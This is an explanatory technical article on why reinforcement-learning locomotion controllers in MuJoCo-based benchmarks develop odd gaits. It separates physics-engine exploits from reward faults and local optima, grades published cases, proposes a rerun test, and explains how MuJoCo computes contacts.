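# How learned controllers exploit physics engines in simulated locomotion

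## What are the locomotion benchmarks, and what counts as exploiting the physics?

Simulated locomotion is the task of making a computer model of a body walk, run or hop. A physics engine, a program such as MuJoCo, PhysX or Bullet, computes how the body moves and what happens when it touches the ground. A second program, the policy, reads the body's sensors and controls its motors. Researchers usually produce the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a training algorithm tries movements, scores them, and adjusts the policy towards those that scored well.

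The method can produce fast, steady running, but policies often earn high scores with movements that no real body could use or that no designer wanted. Some of these movements depend on numerical errors in the engine, some depend on loose scoring rules, and others are poor solutions on which learning got stuck. Each cause needs a different fix, and looking at the movement is rarely enough to identify the cause.

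### The training loop

HalfCheetah, one of the standard bodies, is a flat running figure with one front leg and one hind leg. Each episode, or attempt, starts with the body in a fixed pose plus a little random noise. The policy receives 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the body, the angles of its six driven joints, the speeds at which these eight values change, and the body's forward speed. It outputs six numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torque at each joint.

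The engine applies those torques for one control step, which lasts 0.05 seconds of simulated time. It cannot compute that stretch in one go, so it divides it into five physics steps of 0.01 seconds each. At the end of the control step, the reward rule rewards the distance the body has moved forward during the step and subtracts a small penalty for large torques. Then the policy receives 17 new numbers and the loop repeats. The episode stops after 1,000 control steps, or 50 simulated seconds. Benchmark tables usually report the return, which is the sum of the thousand rewards.

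In Gym, the software library that made these tasks popular, each step takes an action and returns an observation, a reward and two flags. The first flag is set when the simulation reaches a state that ends the task, such as a fall, and the second is set when time runs out.

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) defines the goal of training as maximizing the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), where r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t. The discount factor γ, usually just under one, makes later rewards count slightly less. The paper reports scores without the discount.

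The training algorithm only compares returns, and nothing in this loop refers to a real body, so a metre gained through an arithmetic error raises the return as much as one gained by pushing off the ground.

### The bodies and the two suites

OpenAI released Gym in 2016. Its successor, Gymnasium, is in the hands of the Farama Foundation, and Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* lists eleven tasks that run on that engine, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid stand up. Five of them recur throughout the literature on strange gaits. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* give these default settings for version 5:

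| Body | Shape | Torques set | Numbers sensed | Physics steps per command | Longest episode | Ends early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | flat, front leg and hind leg | 6 | 17 | 5 × 0.01 s | 50 s | never |
| Hopper | flat, one leg | 3 | 11 | 4 × 0.002 s | 8 s | if it falls or tilts |
| Walker2d | flat, two legs | 6 | 17 | 4 × 0.002 s | 8 s | if it falls or tilts |
| Ant | 3D, four legs | 8 | 105 | 5 × 0.01 s | 50 s | if the torso is too low or too high |
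| Humanoid | 3D, two legs and two arms | 17 | 348 | 5 × 0.003 s | 15 s | if the torso is too low or too high |

A "flat" body can move only forwards, backwards, up and down, and can rotate only in that plane, so it cannot fall sideways. HalfCheetah and Ant use the longest physics step in the table, which is five times the shortest.

These are not models of actual machines. The Farama Foundation says they date from around 2012, are not realistic compared with actual robots, and have been kept in every release since version 1. The Ant, for example, is 75 cm tall but weighs only about 911 grams.

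An unrealistic model and an error in the physics are separate problems. If a 911-gram quadruped bounds in a way that no real quadruped could, the engine may have correctly computed the motion of a very odd body. A gait can therefore be impossible on real hardware because of the model alone.

The other main suite, *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), also uses MuJoCo and has equivalents of all the Gym bodies except the Ant. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and a test episode lasts 1,000 steps, so returns range from 0 to 1,000 and are easy to compare across tasks. Locomotion episodes don't end early, so a body that falls has to get up or continue to score badly.

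Tassa and colleagues also checked the tasks for two separate problems. The first is that simulated physics can become unstable, mostly because of errors from dividing time into steps, and learning algorithms are good at finding such instabilities. They trace this observation to Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in 1994 and warned that any bug that leaks energy "will inevitably be discovered and exploited". The second is that a task may have an unintended solution, or "cheat". To address both, they ran several learning algorithms on every task and revised the design until they were satisfied. The claim that the suite's physics is non-exploitable therefore rests on what those 2018 algorithms happened to find and on the designers' judgement of it.

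### Exploit, reward fault, local optimum, or just ugly

A **physics exploit** is behaviour whose reward depends on an error of the physics engine. For example, a Hopper could tap its foot so quickly that the foot is already a centimetre inside the floor when the engine next checks for contact. The engine then pushes the foot out, adding more energy than the tap used, and the surplus carries the body forward. Every simulated gait involves some numerical error, so this one counts as an exploit only because its reward would disappear without the error.

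A **reward fault** is a reward or termination rule that encourages unwanted behaviour even when the physics is correct. Suppose a designer wants the Humanoid to take proper steps and adds a reward each time a foot lands. The Humanoid could then collect the reward by stamping on the spot.

A **local optimum** is a poor behaviour that small changes to the policy cannot improve, so learning stays there. For example, a Walker2d might hop on its right leg and drag the left. Running on both legs would score twice as much, but every small attempt to swing the left leg forward trips the body and lowers the return. Duan and colleagues name standing still and diving slowly forward as apparent local optima early in training, when the body cannot yet get far without falling and the rules penalise both falls and large torques. Walkers trained with REINFORCE, one of their algorithms, tended to jump forward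 and fall over. REINFORCE averaged a return of 507 over training, while a related method, truncated natural policy gradient, averaged 1,383 on the same walker. The reward and the engine were the same for both, so neither can explain the gap.

Some gaits are **merely ugly**. A Humanoid might run fast and upright with its arms flung out behind it because no term in the reward covers arm position. If the designer asked only for speed, the policy has succeeded. Tassa and colleagues explicitly accept running backwards or sideways as a possible solution for their own humanoid. Whether an odd style is merely ugly or a reward fault depends on what the designer wanted, which no measurement of the simulation can show.

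The distinction between bad physics and bad scoring is older than these benchmarks. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection, and separated misspecified goals from exploited bugs. Sims's creatures appear in both categories, under misspecified goals for toppling over to earn a high speed score and under exploited bugs for twitching to draw energy from integration errors.

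The labels can overlap. Learning can get stuck on a mediocre gait that also exploits a contact error, and an engine error may raise the reward only because the reward rule is loose. It is safer to check for each cause separately than to assign each gait to a single category.

### Why a video does not settle it

If a simulated body shivers and drifts forward in a video, the drift could come from the engine pushing its feet out of the floor too hard. It could also be physically realistic, since small vibrating toys do travel across a real table. Or the shivering may be incidental and persist because the reward barely penalizes it.

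Hopper's engine takes 500 physics steps per simulated second. A video that plays at normal speed and 30 frames a second shows about one in every seventeen, so a foot can sink into the floor and leave it again between frames. Video also doesn't show forces. And a video of one policy cannot show that a better gait was available, so it cannot establish that the policy is stuck in a local optimum.

Appearance can even mislead in a consistent direction. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) had four vision-language models, AI systems that take in both images and text, rate the quality of the Humanoid's movement in clips. Jerkier clips got higher ratings, with an average correlation of 0.66 between rating and joint acceleration. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models associate large limb movements with confidence because they learned from footage of people. Human viewers may well do better,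 but a still frame doesn't show acceleration, and acceleration is only a symptom that doesn't show where the energy came from.

### The rerun test

If an exploit is a gait whose reward depends on an error in the simulated physics, we can test for one by changing the error and checking whether the gait still earns the reward. To do this, we freeze the trained policy and measure its average return over many episodes, first under the original physics and then under altered physics.

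Shrinking the physics step is the cleanest change because it reduces the error from simulating time in discrete steps without affecting the body or the task. In Gymnasium, the control step is the physics step multiplied by a setting called frame_skip, so halving HalfCheetah's physics step to 0.005 seconds also requires raising frame_skip from 5 to 10. Otherwise the policy issues commands twice as often as it did in training, which is a different control problem, and a drop in return would not be evidence about the engine.

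Another change is to stiffen the contacts. MuJoCo and similar engines let touching bodies overlap slightly before pushing them apart, and a stiffer setting allows less overlap. This catches exploits that a smaller time step can miss, since a gait may depend on the softness of the floor but hardly at all on the time step. The broadest change is to run the policy in another engine. The contact model, the time-stepping and often much else then differ, so this test covers the widest range of exploits, but its result is the hardest to interpret.

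Robotics groups already do the last of these as a routine check. *Walk the PLANC* (2026), which trains a humanoid to cross stepping stones, reran all its final policies in a separate MuJoCo set-up with its own contact model and motor responses before moving to hardware. This check is meant to find fragile policies, so a policy that collapses in the second simulator could simply be fragile or could have been exploiting the physics of the first.

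A drop in score in another engine is ambiguous evidence of exploitation. In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained 100 policies, each from a different random seed, for every pairing of task and algorithm, and scored each policy in engines it had not trained in. Cart-pole policies, which only have to keep a pole upright on a sliding cart, averaged 194.8 out of 200 in Bullet, where they had trained, but 25.5 on Gym's own cart-pole equations. On a similar pendulum task, the average fell from 182 in Bullet to 2.4 in MuJoCo. A cart-pole has no feet to sink into a floor, and it is hard to see what such a policy could be exploiting. More likely, the versions of the task differ in ways that upset any policy fitted closely to one of them. One set of pendulum policies trained in MuJoCo even scored higher in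 Bullet, averaging 104.9 there and 17.3 in MuJoCo.

The same experiment included HalfCheetah and Ant, but those results are less informative. The HalfCheetah policies scored below zero on average even in their own engines, so they had hardly learned to run. The two versions of Ant differ in what the policy senses, so the physics is not the only difference between them.

A single parameter can make a policy fail in a different simulator, and a researcher who saw only the failure might suspect an exploit. *SKooP* (2026) moved policies for a legged robot from the simulator Isaac Gym to MuJoCo. By default, Isaac Gym sets rotor inertia (the resistance of a motor's spinning part to changes in speed) to zero, a value that causes failure in MuJoCo. With a small positive value, none of the reported runs failed, although the robot followed turning commands less accurately.

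The test therefore needs a control, an ordinary-looking gait for the same body with a similar return, which goes through the same alterations as the suspect gait. Suppose a skimming Hopper and a hopping Hopper both score 3,000. If the skimmer drops to 400 at half the physics step and the hopper keeps 2,800, the case for an exploit is strong. If both drop to 400, the test has shown only that policies for this body are brittle. If both keep their scores, the skimmer's return does not depend on time-stepping errors, and the contact settings and the reward rule are the next things to check.

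A fair comparison requires a gait with about the same speed and time off the ground as the one being tested, as well as a matching score. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) describes methods based on the premise that simulators are accurate for some gaits, such as slow and static ones, and inaccurate for highly dynamic ones. If that is right, a careful shuffle would survive almost any alteration, and every fast gait compared with it would appear to exploit the physics. Several comparison gaits are better than one, because Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro found that transfer varied widely between policies that differed only in their random seed.

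The alteration should also be narrow. *Protective Policy Transfer* (2020) moved Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah policies from the DART engine to MuJoCo and also delayed the motor commands. Making both changes suits the paper's aim of making transfer hard, but in a test for exploits, a drop in performance could come from either one. Some quantities are also unsafe to compare across reruns. Fu and colleagues found that changing the physics step within MuJoCo shifted their measure of joint acceleration by nearly a factor of five, so a gait can seem smoother or rougher on a rerun because the measurement has changed. The return or the distance covered is a better measure.

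When a suspect gait collapses at a smaller time step and the gaits tested alongside it hold up only partly, retraining from scratch at the smaller step can help show whether the suspect gait depended on the coarse one. If the gait reappears with a similar return, it did not need the coarse step. If it doesn't reappear, that is weaker evidence that it did, since a new training run may settle on a different gait just because of its random seed.

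## Which strange gaits have been documented, and how strong is the evidence?

Most of the strange gaits on record are probably local optima. There is less evidence for physics exploits, mainly one online video, a few general remarks by experienced researchers, and Sims's twitching creatures from 1994. None of the written accounts below includes the rerun test, so we can't tell from them whether any of these gaits would keep its return if the engine's errors changed.

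### The HalfCheetah that travels on its back

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), a blog post about the field's failures, includes a video of a HalfCheetah that flips over and then moves forward on its back. The policy was trained with Normalized Advantage Function, an algorithm that learns to predict the long-term reward of each action. Irpan doesn't report the return for this run or how many other runs ended the same way.

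Irpan guesses that training produced this gait in stages. Early on, random movements that made the body fall forward earned more reward than standing still, and the policy soon fell forward every time. After the fall, one large burst of torque produced a backflip, which earned slightly more, and that became a habit too. The body now landed on its back in every episode. The policy could then improve by learning either to get up and run or to push itself along on its back, and Irpan guesses that pushing itself along was easier to find.

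The post does not test this sequence, although it would be easy to check whether the falls came before the flips by comparing copies of the policy saved during training.

The rules of the task do allow such a history. *GEP-PG* (2018), a paper about exploration in reinforcement learning, gives the HalfCheetah reward at each step as

v − 0.1 |a|²

where v is the forward speed and a is the list of six torque commands. The formula has no term for which way up the body is, and falling over doesn't end the episode, so a metre travelled upside down earns as much as a metre travelled on foot. The same paper notes that a cheetah running too fast may fall, which makes the return drop suddenly close to the best gaits. A cheetah already on its back can't lose anything by falling, and this may make the gait even harder to leave.

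*When to Ask for Help* (2022), which studies learning with few resets, also offers some indirect support for the idea that getting up is hard. It uses a modified HalfCheetah and labels any state in which the body has tipped past 120 degrees as irreversible. That version multiplies the torque commands by five, which should, if anything, make getting up easier. But the label is a design choice and doesn't show that no policy could right the body.

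Irpan classifies the gait as a local optimum. He reserves "reward hacking" for clever solutions that earn more reward than the intended behaviour, and he considers those the exception. His other example of a local optimum is Reacher, a two-segment arm that should move its tip to a target. In one run, the initial random weights produced near-maximal commands that spun the arm at great speed. Training never corrected this, because slowing the arm would have taken several exploratory steps in a row.

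His classification seems right, though the reward design also contributed, because a rule that ended the episode when the body turned over would have removed this gait. But if running upright earns more under the existing rule, the main failure is that training didn't find the upright gait.

### A hundred runs of random search

The most systematic evidence about odd gaits comes from an experiment with a very simple training method. Mania, Guy and Recht trained policies without neural networks and described the work in *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* and a longer preprint, *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018). Each policy is a single matrix that multiplies the sensor readings to give the motor commands, and the policy has no memory of earlier steps.

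Training starts with a matrix of zeros. At each update the algorithm draws a set of random matrices δ₁, δ₂ and so on, and for each one runs two episodes, one with M nudged slightly in that direction and one with M nudged the opposite way. It then moves M towards the nudges that earned more:

M ← M + (α / bσ) Σₖ [ r(M + νδₖ) − r(M − νδₖ) ] δₖ

Here r is the return of an episode, ν is the size of the nudge, α is the step size, b is the number of directions used, and σ is the standard deviation of the returns in that batch. Dividing by σ matters because returns vary far more late in training, when a small nudge to a good policy can make the Humanoid fall early.

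For the Humanoid, Mania and colleagues used 230 directions per update, so each update took 460 episodes. They also had to rescale every sensor reading by its running mean and spread, because no linear policy for the Humanoid would train without it. Averaged over three random seeds, the method needed 142,600 episodes, or 310 updates, to reach a return of 6,000.

The best Humanoid policy had an average return of 11,600 over 100 test episodes. Mania and colleagues describe average returns above 11,500 as the highest in the literature at the time. The 11,600 figure is the best result from a grid of settings with three seeds each, so it shows what the method can reach rather than a typical outcome.

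The Humanoid's score includes a survival bonus of 5 for every step it stays up. According to the preprint, a Humanoid that stood still for all 1,000 steps would score 5,000 minus a small penalty. A gait that stays up throughout and scores 6,000 therefore earns only about 1,000 by moving, while the record gait earns about 6,600. The preprint also cites pass marks of 2,500 and 5,280 from earlier papers. A Humanoid could reach the lower one by standing still for half an episode and then falling over.

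When Mania and colleagues trained with the survival bonus included, random search found policies that made the bodies stand motionless for a thousand steps. They call these policies likely local optima and suggest that they arise because the bonus penalises policies that fall early, which the search has to pass through on the way to walking. They removed the bonus during training and restored it for testing. The bonus clearly made standing still harder to escape, but running earned more than twice as much under the same reward rule, so "local optimum" is still the better label.

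The odd gaits persisted without the bonus. Mania and colleagues next ran the method on 100 random seeds for each of six bodies, keeping the settings fixed. They report that it succeeded about 70% of the time on every body except Walker2d, where it succeeded 20% of the time. On the Humanoid, the seeds where training was slow produced many different gaits, including hopping on one leg, walking backwards and swirling.

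The conference paper lists as a contribution a measurement of how often the method finds suboptimal gaits, but its results give the spread of returns across seeds, with no separate count of one-legged hoppers or backward walkers. The best available figure for how often strange gaits appeared comes from a blog post by Recht, who writes that Humanoid training was slow almost a quarter of the time and that those seeds led to peculiar gaits. The preprint's timing results roughly agree. A quarter of the seeds took more than 45 minutes to reach 6,000 on a 48-processor machine, or never got there, while the median was 21 minutes.

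A reasonable estimate is that about one Humanoid run in four learned slowly and produced an odd gait. The overall share of runs with strange gaits could be higher, because some that learned quickly may have looked strange too.

The case for calling the slow gaits local optima is fairly good. All the runs used the same body, engine, reward and settings, and some seeds reached higher returns, so better gaits were possible. The training method only tries small changes and follows the ones that help. If a run levels off at a low return, small changes no longer help, or barely help, which fits the definition of a local optimum. The evidence is less clear for any single gait. Mania and colleagues distinguish seeds that stay stuck from seeds that reach high returns with enough training, but they don't say which gaits belong to which group.

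Their scores also provide a benchmark for Irpan's HalfCheetah. The best linear policy for that body scored 6,722 over 1,000 steps, which means it averaged at least 6.7 metres per second under the reward formula above. A cheetah on its back seems unlikely to move that fast, but this is a guess without a return for Irpan's run.

### Are soft contacts to blame?

A post in Recht's blog series *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning* shows four Humanoid gaits that reach a reward of 6,000, and Recht says none of them looks particularly realistic. He describes even the record policy, which scored 11,600, as "a very goofy gait that might not work in reality".

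Recht argues that the benchmark tasks are easy partly because of the physics engine, MuJoCo. Legged movement is difficult because the forces on the body change abruptly whenever a foot touches down or lifts off, and MuJoCo smooths these changes in order to run fast. As further evidence that the tasks are easy, he notes that random search can solve them with a linear policy.

Recht did not test this by changing the contacts. The argument contains two claims that need different experiments, since soft contacts could easily help the search and still lead to a gait that works on a hard floor. If smoothing makes the tasks easy to learn, training from scratch with stiffer contacts should take more episodes or fail more often. If the gaits themselves depend on the smoothing, the rerun test on a stiffer floor should reveal it.

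Other features of the tasks could make them easy. The Humanoid's motors may be too strong for its weight, or the termination rule may allow postures that a real body couldn't recover from. A linear policy's success shows that the task is easier than many people assumed, but not which part of the simulation makes it easy.

The goofy record gait is therefore the most interesting unclassified case. It isn't obviously a poor local optimum, since nothing known at the time scored higher. It could be merely ugly, or it could owe some of its speed to errors in the simulated contacts, and the published clips and scores fit both explanations. The preprint warns that one algorithm may beat another by "exploiting particularities of the simulator used", but it gives no example, and the conference version omits this warning from its list of recommendations.

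### Behaviour behind the returns

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) studied why published results in the field were hard to reproduce. They ran four standard algorithms on several Gym bodies, with five random seeds for each setting, and found two cases where a controller got a respectable score despite moving poorly.

One strange gait involved Swimmer, a short chain of links that moves through a simulated fluid. Video of a trained policy showed the body curled up and flailing without swimming properly, yet it earned a return of about 130. Henderson and colleagues describe this while discussing Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in each update. TRPO had the highest average return on Swimmer, 214, while the other three algorithms averaged 107 or less. A reader who saw only the learning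 curve would have concluded that training was going well.

Mania's random search reached a return of 365 on the same version of Swimmer, nearly three times that of the flailing policy. The reward formula and the body were the same, so the flailing gait is one of the strongest cases of a local optimum. Errors in ground contact are also an unlikely explanation, because the Swimmer pushes against fluid.

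More worryingly, the preprint also compares how many simulated steps each algorithm needs to reach set pass marks, and the mark for Swimmer is 128.25. The curled-up, flailing policy would pass, so reaching the mark isn't evidence that a policy swims. This doesn't show that any of the policies in that comparison were flailing.

The other case is Hopper under Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that explores by adding noise to its commands. Hopper falls easily, so many exploratory movements end the episode early. Henderson and colleagues note that just surviving all 1,000 steps is a local optimum, because the survival bonus alone yields a return of around 1,000, and they say that DDPG learned to do this.

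The evidence for Hopper is weaker than for Swimmer because Henderson and colleagues infer the behaviour from learning curves. DDPG averaged 1,632, with a 95% confidence interval from 607 to 2,370, so at least some runs must have earned something by moving. It is safer to say that some runs mostly survived than to repeat the original description. TRPO averaged 2,965 on the same body, which confirms that much better policies were available.

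Henderson and colleagues recommend that papers show the trained policy in action as well as report its return. For Swimmer, watching the video was enough to see that the policy's behavior needed explaining.

### Jitter, lopsided gaits and failed backflips

*Towards a virtual stuntman* (Robohub, 2018) describes the typical faults more generally. It was written by the developers of DeepMimic, a computer animation method that trains simulated characters to imitate recorded movement, and it lists jittering, asymmetric gaits and excessive limb movement. It adds that most simulated bodies used in benchmarks only crudely approximate real dynamics, so the characters are prone to exploiting "idiosyncrasies of the simulation" in ways that would be infeasible in the real world.

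This testimony comes from people who had watched a great many trained characters, so it deserves some weight as evidence of how common the faults are. They name no particular body, algorithm or return, so it is much less useful for finding the cause. "Idiosyncrasies" could also cover both engine errors and unrealistic bodies that the engine simulates correctly.

Jitter, at least, can be explained without an engine error. In the HalfCheetah reward, the torque penalty depends on the size of the six commands, not on how quickly they change, so jitter is penalized no more than steady torques of the same size. Even if all six commands switched between −1 and 1 at every control step, the penalty would be only 0.6 per step, or 600 over a full episode, which is less than a tenth of the best linear HalfCheetah policy's score.

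The same post describes two more informative examples that have attracted less attention. In one, a humanoid character was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm, to imitate a recorded backflip. When every training episode started at the beginning of the recording, the character never learned the flip and hopped backwards instead. It learned the flip when episodes could also start partway through, with the character already in the air. In the other, the developers stopped ending episodes after a fall, and the character fell over and mimed the movement on the ground.

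The hopping case is good evidence of a local optimum, because the flip appeared when the developers changed where episodes began without changing the engine or the reward. The miming case is more mixed because the developers changed the termination rule. Continuing the episode after a fall let the character collect reward on the ground, but it also filled the training data with failed attempts. The post doesn't give returns for either comparison, so we can't tell how much reward the poor behaviours earned.

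### Vibrating gaits and joint-limit errors

People often mention policies that move by vibrating their feet against the floor, or by forcing a joint past its limit so that the engine pushes it back too hard. Either gait would be a clear candidate for a physics exploit, but there appears to be no primary report, including from 2025 and 2026, in which researchers traced a trained policy's speed on one of the standard bodies to either kind of engine error.

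Sims's twitching creatures are still the nearest match, but they show only that the phenomenon is possible, not that it happens in MuJoCo. The joint accelerations that Fu and colleagues measured in 2026 don't show that either, since they aren't traced to any engine error. Reports of robots that fly in PyBullet, the Python interface to Bullet, concern a different behaviour.

A good example of the vibrating benchmark gait may well exist in a supplementary video or a physics engine's bug reports. Until someone publishes one with a rerun, the gait is a plausible hypothesis, given what we know about engines.

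### The walker that hooks its legs together

The best-known example of a walking robot that exploits its simulator appears in an article by researchers at the AI company DeepMind. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects cases where a system satisfies the letter of its objective without achieving the intended result. The version on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, includes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the article presents as exploitation of a simulator bug.

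The researchers credit the experiment to *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by the YouTube programming channel Code Bullet. It reportedly used Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine written for games. According to that account, one leg clips into the other, and the overlap creates a force that pushes the body along.

Sliding this way would be a clear example of a physics exploit, because two solid legs can't occupy the same space and a body can't speed itself up by pressing one leg against the other. If the account is right, the sliding should slow or stop once the legs can no longer overlap.

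But the claim traces back to a video made for entertainment. The article's description gives no algorithm, score or number of runs, and doesn't mention a test with different physics settings. The legs might have hooked together because that stabilized the body, while ordinary friction pushed it forward. The exploit is the more likely explanation, mainly because the reported mechanism is so specific. DeepMind's name has given the example more authority than the evidence supports. Since the engine wasn't MuJoCo, the case is weak evidence about the gaits of HalfCheetah or the Humanoid.

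### Grading the cases

The table grades the evidence for the most likely cause of each gait. The evidence is "strong" if a much better behaviour appeared under the same reward and engine, and returns are reported for both. It is "moderate" if the cause fits but part of that comparison is missing, and "weak" if it is based mostly on how the movement looks.

| Behaviour | Algorithm | Return | Source | Most likely class | Support |
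|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah moves on its back | Normalized Advantage Function | not given | Irpan, blog post with video | local optimum | moderate |
| Humanoid stands still | random search, bonus included | just under 5,000 | Mania and colleagues, paper | local optimum, deepened by the reward | strong |
| Humanoid hops on one leg, walks backwards or swirls | random search | not given for each gait | Mania and colleagues, 100 seeds | local optimum | moderate |
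| Humanoid runs with a "goofy" gait | random search | 11,600 | Recht, blog post with clips | merely ugly or physics exploit | weak |
| Swimmer curls up and flails | apparently TRPO | about 130 | Henderson and colleagues, paper with video | local optimum | strong |
| Hopper mostly survives | DDPG | 1,632 on average | Henderson and colleagues, learning curves | local optimum | moderate |
| Humanoid hops backwards instead of flipping | PPO | not given | Robohub, comparison clips | local optimum | moderate |
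| Walker hooks its legs and slides | not given | not given | Krakovna and colleagues, citing a video | physics exploit | weak |

Most of the gaits on this list are local optima, but that may partly reflect how such cases get published. A local optimum is easy to document, since another run with a higher return is enough to reveal it. To document a physics exploit, someone has to suspect the engine and rerun the policy under different settings. Researchers who find an exploit also have a good reason to fix the simulation and carry on, as Tassa and colleagues did when they revised their tasks before release. Irpan similarly says that failures in general are what researchers run into most often and find hardest to write up. The shortage of confirmed exploits is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

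## How does a physics engine compute contacts, joint limits and motion?

At every step, a physics engine calculates which bodies touch, how hard they push on one another, and how everything moves until the next step. Each of these calculations is approximate, and the approximations differ between engines. Knowing what errors they cause helps in judging whether a gait depends on one.

### One physics step

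The engine starts a step with the joint angles, their speeds and the motor torques. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of the engine's documentation that covers its mathematics, links these to the motion in one equation:

M a + c = τ + Jᵀ f

Here a is the list of accelerations. HalfCheetah has nine, three for the torso's movement in its plane and six for the driven joints. M is the inertia matrix, which describes how strongly each joint resists acceleration and how accelerating one joint affects the others. The term c combines gravity and forces from rotation, such as centrifugal force, while τ combines the torques from the motors and any springs and dampers in the joints. The unknown is f, the list of forces from contacts and joint limits. The matrix Jᵀ converts a force at the foot into torques at the joints.

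The step then has four parts:

1. Compute where every body is from the joint angles, and list the pairs that touch or overlap.
2. Compute the accelerations the bodies would have with no contacts or limits, M⁻¹(τ − c).
3. Find the contact and limit forces f, and correct the accelerations for them.
4. Use the accelerations to update the speeds, and the speeds to update the positions.

The engine first detects collisions. A model with n shapes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so MuJoCo discards distant pairs with a quick test and computes exact geometry only for the rest. For each contact it records a point, the direction perpendicular to the surfaces, and a distance, which is negative if the shapes overlap.

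By default, MuJoCo also ignores collisions between a body and the body it is attached to, so a shin can pass into the thigh without producing any contact force. The designer can also switch off collisions between other pairs. Overlapping limbs in a video may therefore result from a modelling choice rather than an engine error.

The engine checks for collisions at only one instant per step. A foot moving down at 1 metre per second can therefore sink up to 10 mm into the floor in HalfCheetah, and up to 2 mm in Hopper, before the engine detects the contact.

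### The ideal contact law, and why it is hard to solve

Perfectly hard bodies obey what engineers call the Signorini conditions, which *Feasible Wrench Set Computation for Legged Robots* (2022) applies to the feet of walking machines. With g for the gap between two bodies and f_N for the force perpendicular to their surfaces, the conditions are

g ≥ 0,  f_N ≥ 0,  g · f_N = 0

The bodies cannot overlap, and the contact force can push them apart but not pull them together. The product of the gap and the force must be zero, so there is a force only when the gap has closed.

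Coulomb's law then limits the sideways friction force f_T by the coefficient of friction μ:

|f_T| ≤ μ f_N

A foot that presses down with 100 newtons on a floor with μ = 0.5 can resist a sideways push of up to 50 newtons. If the push is stronger, the foot slides, and friction stays at 50 newtons and points against the sliding. The rule that friction points against the sliding is called the maximum dissipation principle, because friction in that direction removes kinetic energy as fast as the friction law allows.

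This is easy to work out for one foot but harder for several. Each contact may be open, sticking or sliding, and the engine has to determine which as it computes the forces. An Ant with all four feet near the floor has 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations of these states, and a force on one foot changes the acceleration of the other three. Friction makes the problem harder because the limit on the sideways force depends on the perpendicular force, which in turn depends on the friction.

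According to the MuJoCo documentation, this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, though many practical cases may be quick to solve. The documentation also criticizes the popular engines for responding to this difficulty with poorly documented shortcuts.

The contact problem may also have more than one solution. If the Ant and the floor are both perfectly rigid, its four feet can share its weight in infinitely many ways. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) examines when the motion and the forces are unique, and how the solver affects which solution is selected when they aren't. Two engines can therefore implement the same laws but compute different forces.

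### MuJoCo's soft constraint

MuJoCo avoids the sharp switch between touching and not touching by letting every contact give a little. For a single contact, its rule amounts to

a₁ + d(bv + kr) = (1 − d)a₀

The symbols have these meanings:

- r is the distance between the surfaces, negative when they overlap.
- v is the speed at which r changes.
- a₀ is the acceleration of r without any contact force, and a₁ is the acceleration with it.
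- d is the impedance, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the constraint.
- b is the damping and k is the stiffness.

The contact changes the acceleration by a₁ − a₀ = −d(a₀ + bv + kr). It cancels a fraction d of the acceleration the body would have without it (a₀) and adds a damped spring that pushes the surfaces apart. If the formula gives a pulling force, MuJoCo sets the force to zero.

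The rule comes from a minimization. MuJoCo picks the force f ≥ 0 that makes

½(A + R)f² + f(a₀ − a_ref)

as small as possible. A is the acceleration that one unit of force produces, R is a positive number that softens the contact, and a_ref = −bv − kr is the acceleration of the damped spring. Setting the slope to zero gives f = (a_ref − a₀)/(A + R). MuJoCo chooses R = A(1 − d)/d, so that A/(A + R) equals d. The resulting acceleration is a₀ + Af = d·a_ref + (1 − d)a₀, which rearranges into the rule above.

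With many contacts, f becomes a long list and friction limits also apply, but the function is still bowl-shaped, with exactly one lowest point that the engine can find quickly. This is the main benefit of softness. The single-contact formula then holds only approximately, because contacts affect one another and MuJoCo uses an estimate of A.

Users rarely set b and k directly. They choose a time constant T and a damping ratio ζ, and MuJoCo converts them. If d is constant, the conversion is

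b = 2/(dT),  k = 1/(dT²ζ²)

Substituting these into the rule cancels d on the left-hand side:

a₁ + (2/T)v + r/(Tζ)² = (1 − d)a₀

This is the equation of a damped spring. With ζ = 1, the spring returns to rest as fast as possible without overshooting.

Take a point mass resting on the floor with d = 0.9, T = 20 ms and ζ = 1. Then b is about 111 per second and k about 2,778 per second squared. At rest, v and a₁ are zero and a₀ is gravity, −9.81 m/s², so

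r = (1 − d) a₀ T² ζ² = 0.1 × (−9.81) × 0.0004 ≈ −0.00039 m

The mass sinks about 0.4 mm. The formula does not include the mass, so a gram and a tonne sink equally far under their own weight. However, a given body sinks deeper under a larger load. If the point mass pressed down with ten times its weight, it would sink about 4 mm. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of simulated robot hands, makes the same point about load and depth for softened contacts in general.

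The MuJoCo documentation describes soft contacts as realistic because all materials deform and robot builders often make the touching parts soft on purpose. Overlap between simulated bodies is therefore not always an error, but a particular floor can still be unrealistic. A real rubber pad compresses further under a heavier body, whereas in this parameterization the floor stiffens in proportion to the body's mass. To simulate a foot realistically, an engineer has to measure the real foot and fit the parameters to it.

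Under a constant load such as gravity, the equation describes an ordinary damped spring, which returns less energy than it absorbs. Softness alone therefore cannot add energy, so any gain must come from something else, such as the way the engine divides time into steps.

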